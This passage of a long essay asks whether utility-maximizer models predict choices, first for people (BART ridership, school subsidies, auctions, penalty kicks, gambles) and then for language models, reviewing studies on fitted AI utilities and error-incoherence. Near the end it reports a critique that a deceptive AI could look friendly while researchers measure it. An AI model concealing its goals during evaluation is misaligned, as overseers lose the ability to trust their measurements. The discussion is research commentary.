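Train's paper makes the forecast look less impressive. He separated BART riders by how they reached the station:

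| Way of reaching BART | Predicted share of commuters | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| By bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| By car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Total | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Train then removed walking to BART from the model's options and dropped the four people in the sample who had done it. With those changes, the model predicts a BART share of 6.3 percent, and the actual share is 6.2 percent. McFadden's published shares for cars, carpools and buses also match this version, so his forecast seems to leave out everyone who would walk to a station.

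The 6.3 percent figure isn't a clean out-of-sample prediction, because Train chose what to exclude after he knew the outcome. With nothing excluded, the model predicted 12.3 percent, which was about 80 percent too high. That was an error of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the official forecast. McFadden admits that his team was "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent and overestimated how willing people were to walk. He also calls the accuracy lucky, since the 6.3 percent figure had a standard error of 2.5 points.

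Train looked for the cause of the error. He tried two models in which commuters first choose between cars and public transport and then choose a type of public transport, which weakens the red-bus problem. These models overpredicted the total use of public transport by 35 and 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for the logit model, so the red-bus problem was at most part of the explanation. The team had also calculated walking times from a plan for the 1980 bus network, which made walks to the bus look too short. Something about walking to BART also put people off, which the team couldn't have learned from the data on buses.

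The forecast was also much more accurate for the group than for individuals. In the Nobel lecture's table, 39 of 631 commuters took BART, and the model predicted 40. But its average predicted chance of taking BART was only 29 percent for those 39 people, compared with about 5 percent for everyone else. The model distinguished likely riders from unlikely ones, and its many errors about individuals nearly canceled out in the total.

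Planners elsewhere didn't repeat the success. A 1989 study by Don Pickrell, described in Transfers Magazine (2019), found that forecasts for ten federally funded American rail projects exceeded actual ridership by 65 percent on average. That counts against the planners more than against the logit model, which many of them may not have used properly or at all. Cities that want federal money for a railway also have a reason to forecast high ridership.

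### Predicting a policy from people who never had it

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The government chose at random which villages would get the money first, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing villages. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, used this experiment to test a model of parents who decide each year whether to have another child and whether their children should study or work. They fitted the model only to families who had received no subsidy.

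Researchers can predict the effect of a school subsidy from families who never had one, because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and children's wages differed between villages. Suppose a family has an income of 500 pesos, its child could earn 100, and the subsidy is 60. The family will have 560 pesos if the child studies and 600 if the child works. A family with no subsidy, an income of 560 and a child who could earn 40 has the same choice. If parents care how much money they have and not where it comes from, the second family's behavior predicts the first's.

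The predicted effects of the program tracked the effects measured in the experiment. Projecting past enrollment forward would have predicted no effect, so the model clearly beat that baseline, but it might not have beaten a simple formula relating enrollment to children's wages. Other researchers had published estimates of PROGRESA's effects by the time the first version of the paper appeared in 2002, so those estimates could have influenced the choice of assumptions. The model also predicted that a different set of payments would increase schooling more at a similar cost. A government that tried those payments would provide a better test.

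Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan also tested a maximizing model on new data, using teachers in rural India. In some schools, chosen at random, teachers had to photograph themselves in class each day and earned more if they attended more often. The economists fitted the model to these teachers' attendance, and it predicted fairly well both attendance in the schools with flat pay and attendance after a later change to the bonus.

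### Two auctions with the same best strategy

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £50 to a bidder. Bidding £60 instead of £50 makes a difference only if the best rival bid is between £50 and £60, and then she wins but pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding £40 makes a difference only if the best rival bid is between £40 and £50, and then she misses a profit. So she should bid £50, whatever she thinks the others will do.

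In an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, she should stay in until the price reaches £50. If everyone follows these strategies, the winner in both auctions pays the most that the second-highest bidder was willing to pay.

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin tested this in 1987 with bidders whose values they had assigned. Prices in the ascending auctions quickly settled near the prediction. In the second-price auctions, they averaged about 11 percent above it, and practice didn't remove the gap. A likely reason is that bidders in an ascending auction can see when winning would lose them money. In a sealed second-price auction, someone who bids £60 for a painting worth £50 to her usually loses nothing, because the second-highest bid is usually below £50. She therefore rarely learns that her bid was a mistake.

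Economists have also tried to use a model fitted to one type of auction to predict another. The US Forest Service sells timber in both sealed and open auctions. Susan Athey, Jonathan Levin and Enrique Seira used the sealed bids to estimate what the timber was worth to each kind of bidder, then predicted the outcomes of the open auctions. They found that sealed auctions attracted more small firms and could raise more money, as their model implied. In one of two regions, though, the open auctions raised less than the model predicted for fully competitive bidders. A little cooperation among the bidders would explain this, but that is an extra assumption that the economists couldn't have derived from the sealed bids.

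### Penalty kicks and fourth downs

A football player who always takes penalties to the same side makes the goalkeeper's job easy. Game theory predicts that he will vary his kicks at random, in proportions that leave the keeper nothing to exploit. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta calculated these proportions from 1,417 penalties in professional matches. This is how often kickers scored:

| | Keeper dives to kicker's weak side | Keeper dives to kicker's strong side |
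|---|---|---|
| Kick to weak side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to strong side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

If *k* is the share of kicks to the weak side, the keeper does equally well with either dive when

58.3k + 92.9(1 − k) = 95.0k + 69.9(1 − k)

which gives *k* = 38.5 percent. The kicker then scores about 80 percent of the time whichever way the keeper dives. Kickers actually chose their weak side 40.0 percent of the time. The same calculation for keepers gives 42.0 percent, and they dived that way 42.3 percent of the time.

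The prediction is very close, whereas guessing 50 percent for both would have missed by 8 to 10 points. Palacios-Huerta took the scoring rates from the same kicks he was predicting, so he couldn't have made this forecast in advance. But the scoring rates don't include how often players chose each side, so he couldn't have fitted them to the answer. A forecaster could predict next season's penalties just as well by copying this season's proportions. The theory would be more useful if something changed the scoring rates, such as a wider goal.

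Other sports fit the theory less well. At Wimbledon, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top players won about equally often whether they served to the left or the right, as the theory predicts, but switched sides too often for their serves to be random. Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between choices too often. Kovash and Levitt point out that earlier studies had often been too small to detect such errors.

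David Romer found a larger error in American football. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards. Most teams kick on the fourth, although they could try for the remaining distance. Romer estimated how each choice affected a team's chance of winning, and found that teams kicked about nine times in ten when trying for the distance would have been better. Coaches are highly paid professionals who make this decision every week, but a good choice often turns out badly, so they can't easily learn from experience, and fans may blame them more for an unusual choice that fails. Teams tried for the distance more often in later years, as they hired more statisticians.

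Whether players' skill transfers to other games is also unclear. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that Spanish professional soccer players played a card game with the same structure as a penalty kick almost exactly as the theory predicts. Levitt, John List and David Reiley later found that American soccer players, poker players and bridge players did not play similar games as the theory predicts.

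### Markets full of random traders

Vernon Smith began running small markets in classrooms in the 1950s. He told each buyer what a unit was worth to them and each seller what it cost, and let them call out offers. Suppose four buyers value a unit at £10, £8, £6 and £4, and four sellers have costs of £3, £5, £7 and £9. Economic theory predicts two sales at a price between £6 and £7. At that price only the two buyers with the highest values and the two sellers with the lowest costs gain by trading, and together they gain (10 − 3) + (8 − 5) = £10. Smith found that prices in such markets usually came close to the prediction, even though no trader knew anyone else's value or cost.

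The maximizer model appears to predict these markets well, though traders that don't maximize can produce similar results. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested the model against computer traders that made offers at random, with buyers limited to offers no higher than what the unit was worth to them and sellers to prices above their cost. These traders had no strategy or memory, but they achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains, roughly as much as human traders. Their prices fluctuated more than people's but drifted toward the predicted level.

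The four buyers and sellers show why. Suppose the traders pair up badly, so that the £10 buyer buys from the £5 seller, the £8 buyer from the £7 seller and the £6 buyer from the £3 seller. They still gain 5 + 1 + 3 = £9 out of £10. The rule against trading at a loss prevents most of the damage. Without that rule, random traders did much worse.

So an accurate price forecast in such a market is weak evidence that the traders are maximizing. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that Gode and Sunder's result depends on the pattern of values and costs. When the pattern is less symmetrical, the random traders' average price can be far from the predicted price, while people in many such markets still get close to it. Price forecasts in those markets are therefore better evidence of whether the traders are maximizing.

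In 1962, Gary Becker made a related point about shoppers. Suppose people split £10 between apples and pears at random. On average they spend £5 on apples, which buys 5 apples at £1 each but only 2.5 at £2. Demand falls as the price rises, as the maximizer model predicts, even though nobody is maximizing.

### Contests to predict risky choices

Choices between gambles ought to suit the maximizer model. The researcher sets the prizes and the odds, and there are usually only two options. But people's choices depart from expected utility in a regular way that the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. In a well-known version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 percent of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, this means that

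U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × U(3,000) > 0.2 × U(4,000). So the same people should prefer a 25 percent chance of 3,000 to a 20 percent chance of 4,000. But 65 percent chose the 20 percent chance of 4,000. No utility function for money can fit someone who makes both choices.

Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and others have organized contests to find out which models best predict people's choices between gambles. The organizers publish people's choices in one set of problems, then ask entrants to predict the choices in a new set. Plain expected utility has done badly. In the first contest, in 2008, a version of prospect theory with random errors did best when people read a description of the gambles. Different models won when people had to learn the odds by trying the gambles, because people then tend to give rare outcomes too little weight rather than too much.

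For a second contest, in 2015, the organizers offered their own model, BEAST. It assumes that people have some sense of a gamble's average payoff but also imagine a few possible results. In the model, people sometimes treat all outcomes as equally likely, focus on the worst one, or consider only whether they will win or lose. A variant of BEAST won, and entries that used machine learning without psychology did poorly.

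Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices on about 10,000 pairs of gambles in 2021 and trained neural networks to predict them. Some networks were constrained to follow expected utility theory or prospect theory, while others could learn almost any rule. The constrained networks predicted new choices better when data were scarce, but the more flexible ones did better with enough data. In the models that predicted best, how people value a gamble depends on the other gamble on offer, whereas an expected utility maximizer values each gamble independently. Even with the best utility function a neural network could find, expected utility theory left a lot of predictable behavior unexplained.

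A language model can now predict such choices from a handful of examples. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 how each of 267 people had chosen in 13 pairs of gambles. The model then correctly predicted 74 percent of their choices in 13 new pairs. Given only each person's written description of their preferences, it predicted 71 percent, and it did as well with only two past choices. People who made more choices of the kind Allais described were harder to predict by either method. So some of expected utility's failures may involve people who are hard to predict by any method.

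### A forecaster trained on imaginary maximizers

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, found the maximizer model useful even where most people violate it. They used an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three investments 50 times, at prices that varied widely. Only 20 people passed the GARP test, meaning that some utility function fits all their choices, but people choosing at random would almost never pass with so many varied prices. The average Afriat efficiency index was 0.87.

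The forecasting program was Chronos-2, which Amazon had trained on many kinds of time series. Aguiar and Kashaev trained it further on 50,000 artificial consumers. To create each consumer, a computer randomly split the budget at each new set of prices and kept the split only if the consumer's whole history still passed GARP. The program then predicted a real person's next choices from their first 35 choices and the new prices.

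| Choices predicted | Error when splitting the budget at random | Error before extra training | Error after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.5 | 20.5 | 14.1 |
| Next 5 | 30.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| Next 10 | 29.8 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| Next 15 | 30.0 | 17.3 | 14.2 |

The extra training reduced the error, measured as the distance between predicted and actual purchases, by 17 or 18 percent over the longer periods and by 31 percent for the next choice alone. For the ten-choice forecasts, it improved predictions for 121 people and worsened them for 33. The trained program was somewhat more accurate for people who passed GARP, but the training usually improved predictions for the others too.

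It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from maximization. The artificial consumers always spent exactly their budget, and the original program had probably seen little data like that. The program may have learned mainly that people buy less of something when its price goes up and that their spending has to add up. It would have learned both from Becker's random shoppers too. Separating these explanations would require training a second copy of the program on consumers who split their budgets at random, without having to pass GARP. If that copy did equally well, the improvement would not be due to the artificial consumers' coherence.

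### Which conditions favor the model?

| Case | Can researchers observe the payoffs? | Options | Feedback | Stable rules? | What they predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Partly: time and cost | Seven | Daily | No, a new option | Shares of commuters | Beat the official forecast, but far too high for walkers |
| School subsidies | Partly: wages and subsidies | Few | Slow | No, a new payment | Average effects | Tracked the experiment |
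| Ascending auctions | Yes | Stay or leave | Clear | Yes | Prices | Close |
| Second-price auctions | Yes | Any bid | Unclear | Yes | Prices | About 11 percent too low |
| Penalty kicks | Yes | Two | Clear | Yes | Average proportions | Within 2 points |
| Fourth downs | Mostly | Few | Frequent but noisy | Yes | Teams' decisions | Usually wrong where kicking was a mistake |
| Classroom markets | Yes | Any offer | Frequent | Yes | Prices | Close, but so were random traders |
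| Risky choices | Yes | Two | Often none | Yes | Average choices | Lost to psychological models |
| GARP-trained forecaster | Yes | Any split | Little | Yes | Individual purchases | Helped with most people |

Maximization models are easier to apply when payoffs are observable, options are few and rules are stable, but these conditions don't guarantee accurate predictions. Risky choices meet all three, yet expected utility predicted them less accurately than models that drop some of its assumptions. Maximization models also gave useful forecasts for BART and the Mexican subsidies, where the options or the rules changed.

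Clear feedback seems to matter more. The two kinds of auction are the best evidence, because the bidders' goals and the predicted price were the same in both, but only the ascending auction made overbidding obvious. Penalty takers and football coaches both have plenty of practice, but coaches get a much less reliable signal about which choice was right. McFadden similarly thinks travel forecasts can be roughly right, even though people aren't consistent maximizers, because people learn rules that keep them from acting too plainly against their own interests. The Mexican parents are an exception, since the benefits of schooling take years to appear.

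Predicting averages also helps, but only when people err in different directions. In the BART forecast, errors about individual commuters canceled out. Researchers also predicted averages in the contests on risky choice, but expected utility did badly because so many people departed from it in the same direction.

The forecasts for BART, the Mexican villages and the timber auctions also had the advantage that people's earlier choices had shown how they would trade off the things that were about to change. Commuters were already choosing between time and money before BART opened, as were parents between schooling and a child's wages before the subsidy. The BART forecast was least accurate about walking to the station, where the earlier data were least informative.

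None of this is firmly established. The nine cases are mostly famous studies rather than a random sample, and they differ in several ways at once. Like ad hoc preference fitting, the explanation based on earlier choices has the fault of being fitted to results that were already known. The auction comparison comes closest to isolating a single condition, but even there, bidders in one auction had to name a price while those in the other only had to decide when to stop.

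## Do AI models act as if they had a single utility function?

Language models are easier to test than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, or change a single word, in separate conversations so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Researchers can therefore check whether a single utility function fits a model's choices before using that function to predict its behavior.

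### Fitting utilities to paired choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. A model had to say which outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". Models often answer the same question differently, so the researchers usually asked ten times and also swapped the order of the options. The list allows 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a sample, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility and that they had rarely compared.

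They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. McFadden's model of commuters has the same structure with a slightly different curve.

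Suppose outcomes *x*, *y* and *z* have means of 1, 0.4 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the AI will choose *x* over *y* 73 percent of the time, *y* over *z* 66 percent of the time, and *x* over *z* 84 percent of the time. No set of means and variances would fit an AI that usually chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*.

Capable models rarely had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed cycles, compared with the 25 percent expected if every choice were a coin toss. Larger models were also more decisive, and their fitted utilities better predicted choices left out of the fitting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and predicted 94.4 percent of left-out choices on average. The left-out choices involved the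 same outcomes and the same kind of question as those used for fitting, so these results don't test whether the utilities predict choices in other settings.

Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has −0.6, the lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.2. They compared this with the utility they fitted to the model's choices about the lottery itself. The gap was smaller in models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. This was also true when the question gave no odds and the model had to estimate them, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. Even with a smaller average gap, models could still depart systematically from expected utility, as Allais found people do.

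Two of the other results support the maximizer model less than they first appear to. In 20 short scenarios, the researchers checked whether models valued a situation for what it was likely to lead to, as a maximizer would. When the stated odds were realistic, larger models did this more. When the odds were strange, such as working hard making a promotion less likely, the pattern disappeared. Mazeika and colleagues take this as further evidence that models value some things as means to an end. But a maximizer that believed the stated odds would have valued situations according to them, even when they were strange, so the models may have been relying on what such situations usually lead to.

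The other result is that larger models' choices between money now and money later fit a hyperbolic discount curve more closely than smaller models' do. People's choices often fit such a curve too. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.25 × the number of months it must wait. It takes $1,000 now over $1,200 in a month, because the delayed $1,200 is worth only $960 to it. Offered $1,000 in twelve months or $1,200 in thirteen, it chooses the $1,200, but a year later it will want to switch to the $1,000. The researchers didn't test whether models reverse themselves like this, but if they do, larger models' preferences are less consistent over time in this respect than smaller models' are.

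### What a forced choice hides

GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison but let the model answer that it was indifferent, and the ranking of lives by country disappeared.

A utility function can fit forced choices well even if the chooser has no preference between the options. For example, someone who likes all fruit equally might, when forced to pick, take whichever comes first in the alphabet. Her choices are transitive, and a utility function that ranks apples above bananas and bananas above cherries predicts all of them. That function would be useless for predicting what she would pay to swap a banana for an apple, but it would still help predict her future forced choices. Some AIs will face forced choices too, for example if a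 hospital uses one to decide which patient to treat first.

Many models avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends". When the models were asked directly about their preferences, 48 to 100 percent of their answers were neutral, depending on the model. "Depends" may only mean that the question left out something important. But Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, even though their prompt ruled out the answers that would have revealed a gap in them.

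When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of order. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always answering "A" was the model's way of expressing indifference. When they counted such answers as a 50–50 split, the utilities fit many models' choices much better.

Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album suggests that GPT-4o might have no ranking of the car and $3,000, rather than being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, it should choose $3,001 over the car, but if it had no ranking, it might go on answering "A" at $3,001 and at $3,500. Only indifference fits a utility function, and a jump to $10,000 is too large to distinguish the two.

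Researchers also disagree about how much the way a question is presented affects a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options and placed the questions inside software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, barely changed. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

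Both findings could be right. A list that runs from a kayak to an asteroid impact contains many pairs of options that are far apart in value, and rewording is unlikely to reverse a model's preferences between them. Small changes are more likely to alter answers to survey questions about contested opinions. A forecaster should therefore trust a fitted utility function more when the options are far apart.

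### The test GPT-3.5 passed

Shopping tests let a model divide a budget in any way instead of forcing it to choose between two options. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, waiting, food and sharing with others. Andrews reports that its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's scores in similar experiments.

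This is now mostly of historical interest, and the test was fairly easy. Each task involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which gives an inconsistent chooser few chances to fail GARP, the test of whether some utility function fits a set of purchases. A model could also get a perfect score of 1 by following a rigid habit, such as always spending half its money on each good, because that rule maximizes the product of the two quantities at any prices. Andrews accepts that the test was powerful enough for the study's purposes but expects that using more goods and budgets would reveal more. He also cites a later study in which telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

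### Sensible about money, sensitive to layout

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models more thoroughly in June 2026. They described investments by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had each model choose by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with downloadable weights, they could read the exact probability of each letter from the model's internal scores. For the other five, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities by repeating the question and counting the answers.

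The models did very well on tests of economic substance. When one investment had both a higher return and lower risk than another, all twelve favored it. Their rankings were transitive between 86 and 100 percent of the time. When the researchers gradually improved an investment from worse than a rival to better, the models switched to preferring it at some point, as they should.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that shouldn't matter. In one test, both lettered options were the same investment. A model scores 1 if it chooses each letter half the time, showing no bias toward either, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Another test added a third investment that was worse than the other two. A model scores 1 if this addition doesn't change the odds between the original two.

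| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

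The third score equals 2 / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the factor by which the odds change. GPT-4o's score of 0.301 means the odds change by a factor of more than five, and the smaller Llama's 0.920 means they change by about 17 percent.

Buchanan and Foster point out that a bias toward one letter does no harm when the two investments are identical, but it could matter when they are merely close. The transitivity scores also come from choices the researchers had corrected for position by asking in both orders and combining the results, whereas someone who asks a model once gets the uncorrected choice.

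In each of the three pairs of larger and smaller models in the first six rows, the larger model was at least as transitive but reacted more to the useless third option. The scoring may partly explain this for Llama and Qwen, because the same small change in utility moves the odds further in a model that chooses more decisively, and their larger models were more decisive than the smaller ones. It doesn't explain the OpenAI pair, since the researchers estimated that GPT-4o was less decisive than GPT-4o mini. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend.

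Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility function to each model:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β varied nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for the smaller Qwen to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3. With Qwen's β, a safe investment with an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10 scores about 5.6, and a risky one with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 35 scores about 7.8, so Qwen should choose the risky one. With Ministral's β, the scores are about 4.4 and −3.6, so it should choose the safe one. Both models' choices were transitive more than 95 percent of the time, so a forecaster who knew only that they were coherent couldn't tell which model would choose the risky investment.

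Developers can also change these preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama toward two values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and then estimated values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 from its choices on new menus. The training also raised its score for identical options from 0.84 to about 0.99, so at least some incoherence is easy to train away in a narrow setting.

Training can also make a model more coherent when coherence isn't the goal. An expected-utility maximizer needs consistent probabilities as well as consistent preferences. Andrews cites evidence that language models' forecasts break the laws of probability even when the models reason at length. But he also cites work in which researchers rewarded a model only for accuracy, and its forecasts became more consistent with one another. This supports Bales's modest claim that making AIs competent pushes them closer to maximizing.

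### When AIs fail, do they fail the same way each time?

A maximizer with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AIs do by running the same models on the same tasks many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

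Suppose the right answer is 10, and an AI answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average answer is 13, so bias² is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 13, and error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31 percent. Now suppose a better AI answers 9 and 13 equally often. Its average is 11, so bias² falls to 1 while the variance stays at 4. The total error drops from 13 to 5, but error-incoherence rises to 80 percent.

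The researchers used similar formulas for multiple-choice questions and for code, where they recorded which automatic checks each program passed. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, real software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen 3 family, all from 2025. For most results, the models attempted each question at least 30 times.

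Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in software tasks, with the number of actions. This could be partly because models think longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts showed more error-incoherence than the shorter half, though both were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks bigger reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue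 it reliably.

They also tried averaging several attempts at each question, which divides the variance by the number of attempts but doesn't change the bias. For the AI that answers 9 or 13, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and error-incoherence from 80 to 50 percent. This usually isn't possible for actions like deleting a file or sending an email, because the AI can't undo them and try again.

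### Objections to the study

In a blog post, Hägele and colleagues wrote that as tasks get harder, failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". The LessWrong user RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this draws a conclusion about goals from an unusual definition of incoherence. Under that definition, a powerful AI with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" because nearly all of its error comes from variance, even though it would hardly ever fail. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would also count as perfectly coherent.

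One of the study's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers revised their blog post, and the later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". They still think the measure is useful, because an AI that pursues a different wrong goal on each run is less dangerous than one that pursues the same wrong goal every time.

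RobertM also thinks the paper emphasized the wrong results on model size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. An author replied that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, and that the result for task length is much stronger. This reply seems a fair reading of the data, but its claim is weaker than the blog post's.

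But the result for task length may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers no matter who was reasoning. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out.

Another commenter noted that the best policy is sometimes to vary one's actions, as soccer players do when taking penalties, so a perfect maximizer could look incoherent on this measure. This doesn't undermine the results on exams, where the best answer is the same every time, but it would matter for negotiation, security or war.

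Forecasters of AI risk have the most reason to worry about deception. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away AIs that secretly pursue their own goals, and told another commenter that such an AI could look friendly while researchers were measuring it. A co-author replied that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. But the measure can detect that bias only if some of the bad behavior occurs during the test.

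### Steady preferences and scattered mistakes

As an AI gets more capable, its preferences could become more coherent even if its mistakes on long tasks don't become more consistent. Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure the two. Mazeika and colleagues ask short questions repeatedly and combine the answers, which removes most of the variance. Hägele and colleagues measure that variance, so the same model could look like a maximizer in the first study and incoherent in the second.

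An AI is also more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a longer task. Suppose it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't undo a mistake. It will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time. A better model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will do so 90 percent of the time, but will finish a 1,000-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. People tend to give better models longer tasks, so scattered failures could persist even as each step becomes more reliable. This calculation is too pessimistic because real AIs catch some of their own mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them, possibly because they had more chances to backtrack.

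Varied failures also don't show that an AI lacks a stable goal. A mediocre chess program with some randomness in its search loses in a different way every game, but its goal is always to win. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs will probably fail in varied ways that don't correspond to pursuing any stable goal. Their measurements are stronger evidence that the failures will vary than that the failures won't correspond to a stable goal.

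*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to tell why an AI failed. The AI may have lost track of an instruction it read much earlier, never looked for information it needed, or cared about the wrong things. Researchers could repeat the instruction just before the step where the AI failed, or prompt it to check for hazards first. If it then succeeds, its preferences were probably not the problem. The post predicts that these two fixes would eliminate most failures, but reports no experiment. If the prediction is right, a forecaster who knew an AI's preferences would still need to know how well it keeps track of them over a long task.

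## Do utilities fitted to AI models predict what they do in new settings?

A fitted utility function can predict which of two outcomes a model will pick when asked. Forecasters of advanced AI also need to know what a system will do while working on a task, when nobody has asked what it prefers and its preferred outcome depends on its actions. Studies from 2026 suggest that a model's measured preferences predict what it recommends much better than they predict how well it performs tasks.

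### A prize the model ranks highly

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman started with the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4 percent of the paired choices left out of the fitting. The outcomes in those choices were public policies, or numbers of lives saved from particular countries, religions or animal species. Zhou and Ackerman then entered the models in writing contests. They might ask a model for an essay on bike lanes and say that if it won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas.

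For each comparison, a model wrote two pieces on the same subject. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other AI models judged which piece was better without seeing the promises. The tasks were persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

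Pieces written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. They should have won well over half if the fitted utilities worked as incentives. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a statistically clear advantage.

The same contests did detect other influences on quality:

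| Difference between the two prompts | Side counted | Average wins | Range across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48–54% |
| With or without a plea for maximum effort | With the plea | 76.8% | 62–84% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 54–74% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 30–47% |

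The plea for effort produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, a change that doesn't depend on the judges' taste. A high-ranked prize added fewer than two words.

### Did the models have a reason to try harder?

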